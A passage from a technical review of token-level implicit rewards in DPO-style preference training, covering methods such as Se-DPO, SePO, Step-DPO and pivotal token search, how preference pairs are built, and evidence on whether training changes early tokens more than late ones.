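Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the problem. They argue that a token's reward depends too much on how likely the model is to write it, since a model can be confident and wrong. They also think the reference model adds noise and causes extreme values. In the first argument, they overlook that the log-ratio compares two models, so a token with a probability of 0.99 under both has a reward of zero.

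An experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* also weakens the argument. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start, and the rejected route didn't. The model's implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model couldn't write a single correct route. A model can therefore have accurate rewards for whole responses without being able to generate good ones.

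The same paper identifies a different weakness of implicit rewards, which is their sensitivity to wording. The researchers trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback in two ways, once with the implicit reward and once with a reward computed from the model's hidden state at the end of the response. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate than the hidden-state rewards when the responses had been paraphrased or translated, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. Raising the implicit reward of one answer can leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another answer that has the same meaning but uses different words. These tests concern whole responses, but if the total reward depends on superficial wording, at least some of the token rewards must too.

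In another example, from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly uniform rewards to all tokens of two answers, though it gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, including the number "13". A nearly even split is one of many that produce the right margin, so the loss does not correct it.

Chen and colleagues propose a separate model, Q-RM, whose logits serve directly as token rewards. They train it on preference pairs and then use it in reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, Q-RM raised average accuracy over another token-level reward model by 4.6 points with PPO and by 5.7 points with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. They also found that a conventional reward model could rank whole responses more accurately than Q-RM and still be less effective for training, so accuracy on whole responses is a poor test of token rewards.

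A rejected response can contain good choices, so it is also a mistake to judge a token by the response it occurs in. In the tree, AD loses to AC, but the reward of +0.479 for AD's first token is still correct. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) makes this mistake when it interprets a large token reward in a rejected response as excessive confidence in poor text.

### Token rewards that change during training

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked implicit token rewards while training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples. It recorded the rewards for 200 examples at 15 points across the whole run and ranked the tokens at each point by absolute reward. Only 56% of the top tokens early in training were still among the top tokens late in training.

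If the top tokens are the highest fifth, as in the paper's plots, chance alone would give a 20% overlap. The early ranking therefore contains some lasting information. Rankings also naturally change, since every token reward starts at zero and the theory describes only the optimum.

Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking gradually settled. They suggest that the odd rewards reported by Chen and colleagues are a feature of early training, not a basic flaw. The evidence doesn't support this, because a ranking can settle on the wrong tokens. Some settling is also inevitable, since they measured it against the final model. In their main experiments the learning rate shrank towards the end, and if it did here too, the last checkpoints could hardly differ.

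Their method, Se-DPO, uses the current token rewards to weight the loss throughout training:

L = −log σ(Σ_t w⁺_t βρ⁺_t − Σ_t w⁻_t βρ⁻_t)

where ρ is a token's log-ratio. A tiny neural network computes each weight w from the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Zhao and colleagues include entropy because rewards fluctuated more during training where the reference model was uncertain. The weights in each response are then scaled to an average of 1. For roughly the first 4% of training all weights are 1, because the rewards are still close to zero.

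The theory doesn't cover unequal weights, because the soft values of neighboring tokens no longer cancel and the weighted sum isn't a total reward minus a constant. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that terms depending on the context remain after the responses diverge, and they call their loss an approximation. Shared opening tokens don't cancel completely either, since the scaling usually differs between the two responses.

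The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM labeled the pairs. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, and MT-Bench gives answers to 80 questions a score out of 10. The frozen version computes the weights once, at the end of the initial 4%, and then keeps them fixed.

| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
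|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Frozen weights | 42.3% | 31.2% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Frozen weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO won far more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but it scored lower on MT-Bench than DPO and even the original model. With PairRM labels, it scored above 9 in writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but only 3.9 in mathematics, 4.5 in reasoning and 4.6 in coding. With ArmoRM labels, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 21% longer than DPO's. Length doesn't explain the whole gain there, because the length-controlled win rate also rose, from 38.2% to 47.4%.

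Zhao and colleagues take the gap between Se-DPO and the frozen version as evidence that weights should change during training. But the frozen version uses rewards from a point when they are mostly noise. Freezing weights taken from a fully trained DPO model would be a fairer test of whether updating them matters.

In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, weighting tokens by reward size alone improved on DPO, so the rewards seem to contain useful information. But dividing reward size by entropy, as the paper recommends based on its analysis, wasn't consistently better than using either one alone.

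*2D-DPO* instead weights the implicit token rewards by GPT-4o's scores for each sentence. The gains over DPO were small. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 29.4% to 30.3% for a Qwen model and from 25.9% to 27.0% for a Llama model, with confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

### Training only on tokens with extreme rewards

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one model's token rewards to choose which tokens another model trains on. The method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model with DPO, then selects the 30% of tokens with the highest implicit rewards in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected response. A larger model trains only on these tokens, with a loss similar to SimPO's that compares their average log-probabilities.

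The oracles had about 1 billion parameters and were trained on all of UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.4% | 7.8% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
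| Llama 2 13B | 8.4% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 17.5% |

SePO also had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all five models. It did worse on the mathematics and coding questions in MT-Bench, where it led in only 40% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts chains of reasoning.

Leaving tokens out may explain little of the advantage over SimPO. When Yang and colleagues increased the selected share of tokens from 10% to 50%, the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8.4% to 14.8%, then stayed at about 14.7% for larger shares. Training on nearly all tokens therefore also beats SimPO's 13.6%. For this model, the advantage probably comes from other differences between the two methods, such as SimPO's required lead γ. The selected tokens seem to contain most of the useful signal, but dropping the others brought little or no benefit.

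The results depended heavily on the oracle's training data and size. TinyLlama ended up worse than before preference training when the oracle was trained on less than 40% of UltraFeedback. The threshold was 50% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 70%, or about 43,000 pairs, for the 13-billion-parameter one. For Pythia 6.9B, an oracle with 410 million parameters gave a win rate of 13%, but one with 70 million gave only about 5.7%, hardly better than the 5.0% before training.

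These results show that the choice of tokens matters and that a well-trained oracle selects better tokens than a poorly trained one. The results don't show how good its selection is, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with a random 30% of tokens. They also had GPT-4 assign token rewards to 1,000 examples, and found that about 36% of the tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the reward. Checking whether the oracle selects the same tokens as GPT-4 would test its selection more directly.

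SePO did have an advantage on weaker data. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's older dialogue pairs, DPO lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 7.4% and SimPO to 7.5%, while SePO raised it to 8.8%. On Arena-Hard, SePO raised the win rate from 12.0% to 13.6%, and all the other methods lowered it.

Like ConfPO, SePO can leave shared opening words in the loss, because it selects tokens with high rewards in the chosen response and low rewards in the rejected one. The oracle's reward for such a word can be informative only if other pairs in the oracle's training data diverge at or before that word.

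## How the construction of pairs sets where they diverge

The position k where two responses diverge depends on how the preference pairs are built. Two answers that a model writes independently may diverge within a few words. If a developer creates a pair by changing one figure near the end of a long answer, the terms for the hundreds of shared tokens before it cancel, and only the last few tokens contribute to the loss.

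### Independent samples

Suppose one model writes both responses to a prompt. As long as the two texts are identical, they have the same context c, and the chance that they also agree on the next token is

m = Σ_a π(a | c)²

If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and two other words 0.05 each, m is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.005, or about 0.46. The value of m always lies between the square of the top token's probability and the probability itself.

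If m were the same at every position, the shared prefix would have at least j tokens with probability m^j. Adding these probabilities for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the mean length of the shared prefix, ignoring the end of the response:

m + m² + m³ + … = m / (1 − m)

| m | Mean shared prefix | Pairs that diverge at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 token | 50% |
| 0.80 | 4 tokens | 20% |
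| 0.90 | 9 tokens | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19 tokens | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 tokens | 1% |

A few long prefixes raise the mean. At m = 0.95, about half of the pairs share 13 tokens or fewer.

In practice, m varies by position, because a model puts nearly all its probability on one token when finishing a word or a stock phrase but often spreads it over several when starting a sentence. The length of the shared prefix also depends on the order of these positions. Suppose that in every run of ten tokens, nine have m = 1 and one has m = 0.5, so the average m is 0.95. The mean shared prefix is 19 tokens if the token with m = 0.5 comes last in each run and 10 tokens if it comes first.

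How often two independently sampled responses diverge at the first token depends on the model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, its most probable opening token had an average probability of 0.653, so at least a third of pairs would diverge at the first token. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening token, so almost none of its pairs would diverge there.

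The opening token also had little effect on whether the Qwen model solved the problem. When Kim and No forced the model to begin with its 20th most probable token, 85.4% of its answers were correct, compared with 87.7% when it began with the most probable. So if two solutions diverge at a word like "First" or "To", the full push at position k trains a choice that has little effect on correctness.

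In UltraFeedback, the responses come from several models. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the dataset has four responses per prompt, and the usual version pairs the one GPT-4 scored highest with a random one of the other three. Two models produce the same next token after context c with probability Σ_a π₁(a | c) π₂(a | c), which can be much lower than the probability for two samples from one model. If one model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "The" 5% of the time, and the other does the reverse, their first words match about 9% of the time, compared with about 81% for two samples from the same model.

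Published measurements of shared-prefix lengths in common preference datasets are hard to find, although a short script could compute them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a related quantity, the cosine similarity between embeddings (vectors that summarize a text's meaning) of the chosen and rejected responses. This similarity was fairly low in every dataset examined, including the preference data for the open model Tülu 3. That is only weak evidence of early divergence, since two responses can share a stock opening and have little else in common.

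Pairs drawn from less varied responses should diverge later. *C2* (2026) sampled eight responses for each of 20,000 prompts and used reward models to select pairs for DPO. Replacing a baseline reward model with C2's raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 6 points for Tülu 3 and by 2.7 points for Qwen3. *C2* attributes the difference to Qwen3's less diverse responses. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

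### Edited responses

Editing an existing response gives closer control over where the pair diverges. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a language model rewrites the rejected response, changing only the undesirable tokens and using the chosen response as a guide. This rewrite then replaces the chosen response. The paper's rationale is that separately written responses are only weakly related, while an edited pair concentrates training on the differences that matter. Editing can also mean damaging a good response, as Fodeh and colleagues did with their structured records.

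The first edit determines k. One edit at a random position in a 200-token response falls at position 100 on average. With four random edits, the first falls at about position 40. The unchanged words after that point still have terms in the loss, though many of these nearly cancel.

Researchers disagree about whether rejected responses should be much worse than chosen ones or only slightly different. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives an answer for the case where chosen responses are samples from the reference model. If π_target is the model we want, DPO recovers it when the rejected responses come from

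π_rej(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_ref(y) / π_target(y))^β

With β = 0.1, a tenfold difference in the target's preference between two responses changes their relative frequency among rejected responses by a factor of only 1.26. When β is small, each ideal pair is therefore close to two independent samples from the same model. But each pair then carries very little information about which response is better, so learning from them could take a very large dataset.

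### Branching at the first wrong step

For mathematics, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built pairs that share a correct partial solution and then differ in one step. They had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person then checked each solution until the first wrong step, which became the rejected response. To get the chosen response, they let the model continue several times from the last correct step and took the next step from a continuation that reached the right answer. (A lucky continuation can contain a wrong step, so the chosen steps may need checking too.)

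One of their problems reduces to finding the smallest positive number that has the same remainder as −2505 when divided by 12. In the rejected step, the model adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. In the chosen step, it divides by 12 and correctly gets a remainder of 3. But the two steps diverge at their first words, "We" and "Now", well before the wrong sum. So even in a step-level pair, the first differing token can be harmless and the error can come later.

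Lai and colleagues argue that most wrong solutions begin correctly, so rejecting the whole solution also penalizes good steps. This happens when the two solutions are written independently and word their correct steps differently, but not when they share those steps word for word, because identical steps cancel.

The dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Training on it raised the accuracy of six fine-tuned models on MATH by 1.0 to 3.0 points, with the largest gain for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. A comparison with ordinary DPO used 5,000 pairs:

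| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test set has 5,000 problems, so Step-DPO's lead over DPO is 40 problems for the small model and 80 for the large one. The lead for the small model could easily be due to chance.

The source of the correct step may also matter. The 7-billion-parameter model reached only 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections instead of the model itself. Lai and colleagues explain that the model gives GPT-4's steps a much lower probability, which is hard for training to raise. The difference is 35 problems, so this too is weak evidence.

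### Branching at a single token

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) introduces pivotal token search, which Microsoft used for its 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4. It produces preference pairs in which each response is a single token. The search starts with a solution to a question whose answer software can check. At any point in the solution, one can estimate the chance of success by sampling many continuations and counting how many end with the right answer.

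The search compares these estimates at the two ends of a stretch of text. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. A single token that changes the chance of success by more than the threshold is pivotal. The text before the pivotal token becomes the prompt. A token that raises the chance of success becomes the chosen response, and one that lowers it becomes the rejected response.

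For a 512-token solution with one pivotal token, this takes about 11 estimates instead of more than 500. But the search can miss tokens, because a rise and a later fall in the same stretch can cancel out.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* illustrates the reason for the method with a solution by GPT-4o. The model happened to write "negative", which had a probability of 0.31 and made success likely. It then wrote "(a", which had a probability of 0.12 and put the solution at risk again. If DPO used the full solution as a chosen response, it would strongly raise the probability of "(a" because that token was so improbable. Many other improbable tokens would add noise and dilute the signal from "negative". The report also argues that comparing token probabilities means little once two texts have diverged, so the signal should come from the first tokens after that point.

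The argument about "(a" fits the gradient formula, in which improbable tokens have larger terms than predictable ones. But the formula doesn't imply that the first differing token of an arbitrary pair matters. That token may be as unimportant as "First" or "To". The search avoids this problem by selecting positions where the choice of token affects the outcome.

A pivotal token needn't be a mistake. In one example, the model could solve an equation either by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but this model was more reliable with cross-multiplication.

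The dataset had about 250,000 pairs, including 133,000 from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics and 38,000 from programming. Microsoft used only questions the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or hard ones. A second round of DPO used about 850,000 pairs of full-length responses, most with labels from GPT-4o. The report also tests each round alone:

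| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens | Full-length pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Pivotal-token pairs did better on MATH, while full-length pairs did better on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers. The two rounds also differed in their prompts, labels and number of pairs, so these results can't show that single-token pairs are better in themselves. The pivotal-token pairs' gain of nearly 10 points on Arena-Hard is surprising because they came mostly from multiple-choice questions and mathematics.

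Because one token has to supply the whole margin, the gradient on it shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, increasing the odds of the chosen token against the rejected one 1,000-fold gives a margin of 6.9 and lowers the factor σ(−βΔ) only from 0.5 to 0.33. Likelihood displacement can still occur with single-token pairs. Razin and colleagues produced their most striking cases with pairs like "No" and "Never".

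### What shorter responses change

Step-DPO and pivotal token search change what DPO trains on by letting the developer choose the context where pairs branch and by leaving out all the text after the chosen and rejected step or token. Both also put the shared text in the prompt, but in plain DPO this has no effect because the shared tokens cancel.

Leaving out later text removes most of the gradient dilution, but it makes the label more important. If the responses stop early, they don't show how each would have turned out, so the label has to reflect how each option is likely to turn out. Labels from pivotal token search do this directly because they are based on a comparison of the chances of success after each option.

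*GPO* (2025) proves a related result for reasoning steps. The proof assumes that the reference model generates the shared steps and both candidates for the next step, and that preferences depend on each candidate's advantage, which is how much it improves the expected outcome if the reference model finishes the solution. Step-level DPO then has the same optimum as training on the reference model's own steps, with each step weighted by exp(advantage / β).

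This advantage measures how well the old model would continue, on average. The soft value gives more weight to the best continuations, so the two can rank steps differently. A step that starts a difficult but excellent approach may get a low advantage if the old model usually fails to complete it.

GPO's version of DPO, which focuses on critical steps, beat plain DPO on all seven reported scores by 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains were both from 20.0% to 26.7%, which would each be only two more problems solved on a 30-problem test.

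Choosing a shared context trains the model on comparisons between two continuations of the same long partial solution, which independent sampling almost never provides. With m = 0.95, only about one independent pair in 2,200 shares its first 150 tokens. The other pairs still train the tokens at position 150, but after different prefixes.

The comparison by Lai and colleagues changes both the context and the length of the responses, so it can't show which change helped. Letting both responses continue to the end after branching at the same step could separate the two effects.

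| Construction | Where the pair diverges | Tokens with terms in the loss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | At the first chance difference, often early | Nearly all of both responses | Many terms have little to do with the preference |
| Edited response | At the first edit | The edit and everything after it | The edited text may be unlike the model's own writing |
| Step-level pair | Within the first wrong step, often at its start | At most one step per response | Earlier steps get no direct training |
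| Single-token pair | At a token that changes the chance of success | One token per response | Finding the token requires many sampled continuations |

### Developments since 2024

Later work on step-level pairs has mostly automated the labeling or extended it to more steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline and labels the steps with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) criticizes Step-DPO for training only on the first wrong step, and uses such scores to weight all the steps.

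The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes other methods that find good and bad steps by tree search. It also covers pairs for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through a series of actions. One method, CausalFlow, changes individual steps of a failed attempt to find which ones caused the failure, then pairs each of those steps with a corrected version.

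Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of pivotal tokens in *Cliff Tokens*. They sampled 64 continuations after every token and called a token a cliff if the chance of success fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. When the chance of success is near one half, this requires a drop of about 0.24. They criticize the fixed threshold of 0.2 in the Phi-4 work for ignoring noise, but this criticism matters less with many samples. In the GPT-4o example, which used 529 continuations per token, a jump of 0.2 is more than six standard errors.

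Fresh samples confirmed that cliff tokens matter. When Llama-3.1-8B continued failed solutions to grade-school problems from just before the first cliff token, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it.

Ko and colleagues then trained models with single-token DPO pairs at the cliffs. Accuracy improved more where the model had been uncertain or had sampled a token other than its top choice than at "deterministic" cliffs, where it had given the harmful token a probability close to 1. This follows from the softmax, since a larger gap in probability takes a larger change in the logits to close. If the harmful token has a probability of 0.99 and the better one 0.005, the difference between their logits has to change by 5.3 before they are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it has to change by only 0.5.

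Deterministic cliffs were more common in larger models, rising from 30% of cliff tokens in the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 48% in the largest. Single-token pairs may therefore become less effective as models grow.

The sampling takes a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions, or about 2.5 GPU-hours each, although testing only some positions would take far less. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) investigates a possible shortcut. It measures how often solutions succeed after different next tokens in the same context, and tests whether a simple linear function of the model's internal values can predict the differences.

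Microsoft used other methods for the next model in the series. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, it fine-tuned Phi-4 on solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, then trained a "plus" version with a short phase of reinforcement learning based on final answers.

### The cost of branching late

Pairs that branch late don't directly train earlier choices. In the two-step tree, a model trained on just AC and AD chose the better first token only half the time. Similarly, if a model solving a math problem chooses a clumsy method in step 1 and makes an arithmetic error in step 4, a step-level pair that branches at step 4 trains it to fix the arithmetic but doesn't directly train it to choose a better method.

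*CPL* (2024) similarly criticizes pairs built around the first error for exploring too little of the space of possible solutions. It instead trains on the steps of a plan and includes an estimate of each step's advantage in the DPO loss. Pivotal token search can also find early choices, but only if the chance of success changes enough at a single token. A bad plan that gradually lowers that chance over 30 tokens may contain no pivotal token.

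The branching contexts can also go out of date. They come from the model before training, and the average log-ratio of that model's own tokens falls as training changes its predictions. If the fall averages 0.02 per token, a 150-token partial solution typically becomes about 20 times less likely (e³ ≈ 20). This may not matter if the trained model writes similar solutions in slightly different words, because what it learned can carry over, but it matters more if the model has switched to another method and now makes different mistakes.

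A developer can avoid this by collecting new branching points as the model changes, though that takes more sampling and labeling. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) takes contexts where the current model fails, has an editor correct the next span of text, and trains the model on the corrections with an ordinary supervised loss. The paper also gives a DPO version, which would lower the probability of the model's original text as well, but leaves a systematic comparison of the two to future work.

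## Whether preference training changes early tokens more than late ones

Several studies suggest that preference training mostly changes the beginning of a response, while one found a signal that grows towards the end. Part of the disagreement comes from the term "position bias", which has at least four meanings. The plain DPO loss treats all positions from the point of divergence onwards alike. Whether the trained model's predictions change more near the start is an empirical question that the usual evidence can't settle.

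### Four meanings of position bias

In one sense, preference training changes early tokens more than late ones if early tokens have larger coefficients in the loss. Zhao and colleagues describe standard DPO as applying the same β at every position, so it has no position bias in this sense from position k onwards.

"Changes early tokens more" could also mean that early tokens have larger gradients. The size of a token's gradient depends on how predictable the token is, so if a text gets easier to predict as it goes on, the gradients shrink along the response even though every token has the same coefficient.

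People also use the term for the change in the model's predictions after training. Researchers usually measure this as the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model at each position. The change includes indirect effects, so it can be large even in a shared prefix, which contributes nothing to the loss.

Finally, position bias can already be present in the data before training. In some pairs the opening sentence reveals which response is better, while in others an error near the end determines it.

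The four measures can disagree. Suppose two 300-token answers to a history question open with "Sure" and "The", and the annotator rejects one only because of a wrong date at token 200. Every position has the same coefficient, but the logit gradient has a length of 1.41 at the opening word and at most 0.14 at the wrong date, if the model gives that date a probability of 0.9. All the information about the preference is at the date. The opening may hardly change over the whole of training if "Sure" opens chosen and rejected responses equally often across the dataset, because the updates to it then roughly cancel.

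### Reward models trained on truncated responses

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the early part of a response, or even a few tokens, often reveals which response in a preference pair is better. In their example, two answers to "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" begin "9.9 is greater" and "9.11 is greater", so the first sentence is enough to identify the better answer.

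To test the idea, they cut the responses in three public preference datasets to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens. They trained reward models on the full and the truncated data, starting from Google's small model gemma-2b-it. Then they measured accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, which is how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They later repeated the test with SHP, a dataset in which people wrote the responses.

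| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Reward models trained on the first half of each response did about as well as those trained on full responses, and on RLHFlow they did much better. The improvements came mostly from Reasoning, one of RewardBench's four categories. On RLHFlow, Reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% at the 50% cut, while the other three categories changed by less than three points. On Skywork, Reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0% at the 40% cut, but Chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. Perhaps the later parts of the responses contained a pattern that misled the reward models on reasoning problems,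 but the drop on Chat shows that they also contained useful information.

The smaller differences also depend on how one combines the four categories. The reported totals aren't plain averages. With plain averages, the 40% cut lowers Skywork's accuracy from 75.9% to 75.2% and raises UltraFeedback's from 71.1% to 72.4%, which reverses both reported results.

Cutting by percentage also preserves the relative lengths of the full responses. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, keeping the first 25% leaves 100 and 50. A reward model can still learn from this difference that annotators prefer longer answers, although the full response's length isn't a property of its opening. Cutting every response after the same number of tokens would remove most of this information about length.

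### Concentrated or repeated information

Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models for four qualities that UltraFeedback rates: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Their average test accuracy was 88.0% with full responses, 88.3% at 50%, 79.5% at 20% and 70.5% at 10%.

Early text would predict the label fairly well even if the information were spread evenly. Suppose every stretch of text adds the same amount of independent, noisy evidence. The evidence then grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the noise in proportion to the square root of the length. If one keeps a fraction f of each response, the accuracy is

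Φ(z√f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z follows from the accuracy with the full text. For a full-text accuracy of 88%, this gives 80% with half the text, 70% with a fifth and 64% with a tenth.

If the test responses were also truncated, which is unclear from the paper's description, the higher measured accuracies mean that the first part holds more than an even share of new information. But repetition within a response produces the same pattern. A writer who misunderstands the question in the first paragraph usually still misunderstands it in the last, so either half might be enough to identify the worse answer.

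Training on the second halves alone would show whether the information is concentrated at the start, in which case accuracy should drop sharply, or repeated throughout, in which case it should stay high. Qi and colleagues kept only the openings, so their results fit both explanations. On SHP, accuracy fell by only three points at the 25% cut. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to text written by language models, but it doesn't distinguish concentration from repetition either.

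### DPO on truncated pairs

In the same paper, Qi and colleagues applied the test to DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full and truncated Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o judge the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.45% | 22.37% |
| Full responses | 24.90% | 23.92% |
| First 50% | 25.19% | 24.15% |
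| First 40% | 24.85% | 23.57% |
| First 33% | 23.51% | 23.43% |
| First 25% | 21.13% | 20.96% |

Training on the first half of each response did as well as training on full responses, but DPO on full responses gained only 3.5 points. With 805 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each raw win rate, so the experiment can't detect a moderate loss from truncation. Training on only the first quarter of each response produced no gain, which doesn't fit the idea that a few tokens are often enough.

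In the workshop version of the paper, Qi and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that DPO itself may fail to learn preferences beyond the first positions. Full and truncated responses would then give similar results even if the later text contained useful information.

If truncation leaves the two responses in a pair identical, all their tokens cancel and the margin is zero for every setting of the parameters. The loss is then always log 2 and its gradient is zero, so the pair contributes nothing to training. Heavier truncation can therefore reduce the number of useful pairs as well as their length. This hardly matters for independently written answers, which usually diverge early, but it would remove most of the signal from pairs that differ by one late edit.

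Cutting responses by percentage can even create a spurious difference. Suppose the chosen response has 220 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and they share their first 120. A 50% cut leaves 110 and 100 tokens, all of them shared text. The last ten tokens of the longer truncated response have no counterpart in the shorter one, so DPO raises their probability, although the annotator's reason for the preference comes later. If the longer response were the rejected one, DPO would lower their probability instead.

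### Early rewards as forecasts

In another test, Qi and colleagues truncated Skywork responses and checked whether the chosen response had the higher implicit reward. They computed the rewards with an existing Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO, using its supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. Accuracy rose as they kept more of each response, but it was already high when they scored only the beginning.

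Under the theory of implicit token rewards, an early score can be accurate even when the decisive text comes late. For an optimal model, the implicit rewards of an unfinished response include its soft value, a forecast of the rewards still to come. An accurate early score therefore shows that the opening predicts how the response will turn out. For example, a clumsy first step in a proof can predict a wrong conclusion without being the reason anyone rejects the answer.

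### Changes in prediction by position

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the same two Llama 3 models at each position. They drew 1,000 instructions from two training sets, generated a response to each, and estimated the divergence from 1,000 sampled tokens per position. The divergence was high for early tokens and fell substantially over the first 500 positions. D2PO, a DPO variant that gives early tokens more weight, is based partly on KL curves for three models.

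They also tested how much the early differences matter for the quality of a response. The DPO model wrote the first t tokens and the reference model wrote the rest. A separate reward model scored the results, and the researchers compared this strategy with mixing the two models at every position:

π_mix(a | c) ∝ π_ref(a | c) · [π_DPO(a | c) / π_ref(a | c)]^a₀

A mixing strength of a₀ = 0 gives the reference model, and a₀ = 1 gives the DPO model. At the same total KL divergence, switching back to the reference model gave a higher reward than mixing.

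This experiment is more informative than the KL curve because it changes how the text is written and then measures the effect. It shows that the reference model can continue a DPO model's opening well. But it doesn't include the reverse test, in which the reference model writes the opening and the DPO model continues it. Without that test, we can't compare the value of early and late changes.

A second strategy in the same experiment used the DPO model wherever it diverged from the reference model by more than a threshold, early or late, and the reference model everywhere else. This also beat mixing. The advantage may therefore come from using the DPO model where the two models disagree most, which is often near the start, rather than from position itself.

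Other kinds of training give similar curves, with some exceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) counts how often instruction-tuned models and their base models differ in their most probable next token. On text by the leading model, this rate falls and then stays low. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and measures position as a fraction of the response's length. The average divergence is highest near the beginning, drops in the middle and rises slightly at the end. Individual responses vary widely, with large changes scattered throughout.

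A change at the end of responses is easy to miss in a curve that counts positions from the start, because responses end at different positions. The end marker, which is the last token of a response, can be among the tokens that DPO changes most. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares DPO models trained from Mistral 7B with their reference model on UltraFeedback's validation set, and finds that only a small subset of tokens changed greatly in probability. A weaker KL constraint produced a larger change for the end marker, and the models generally wrote longer answers.

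### A theoretical argument for small late gradients

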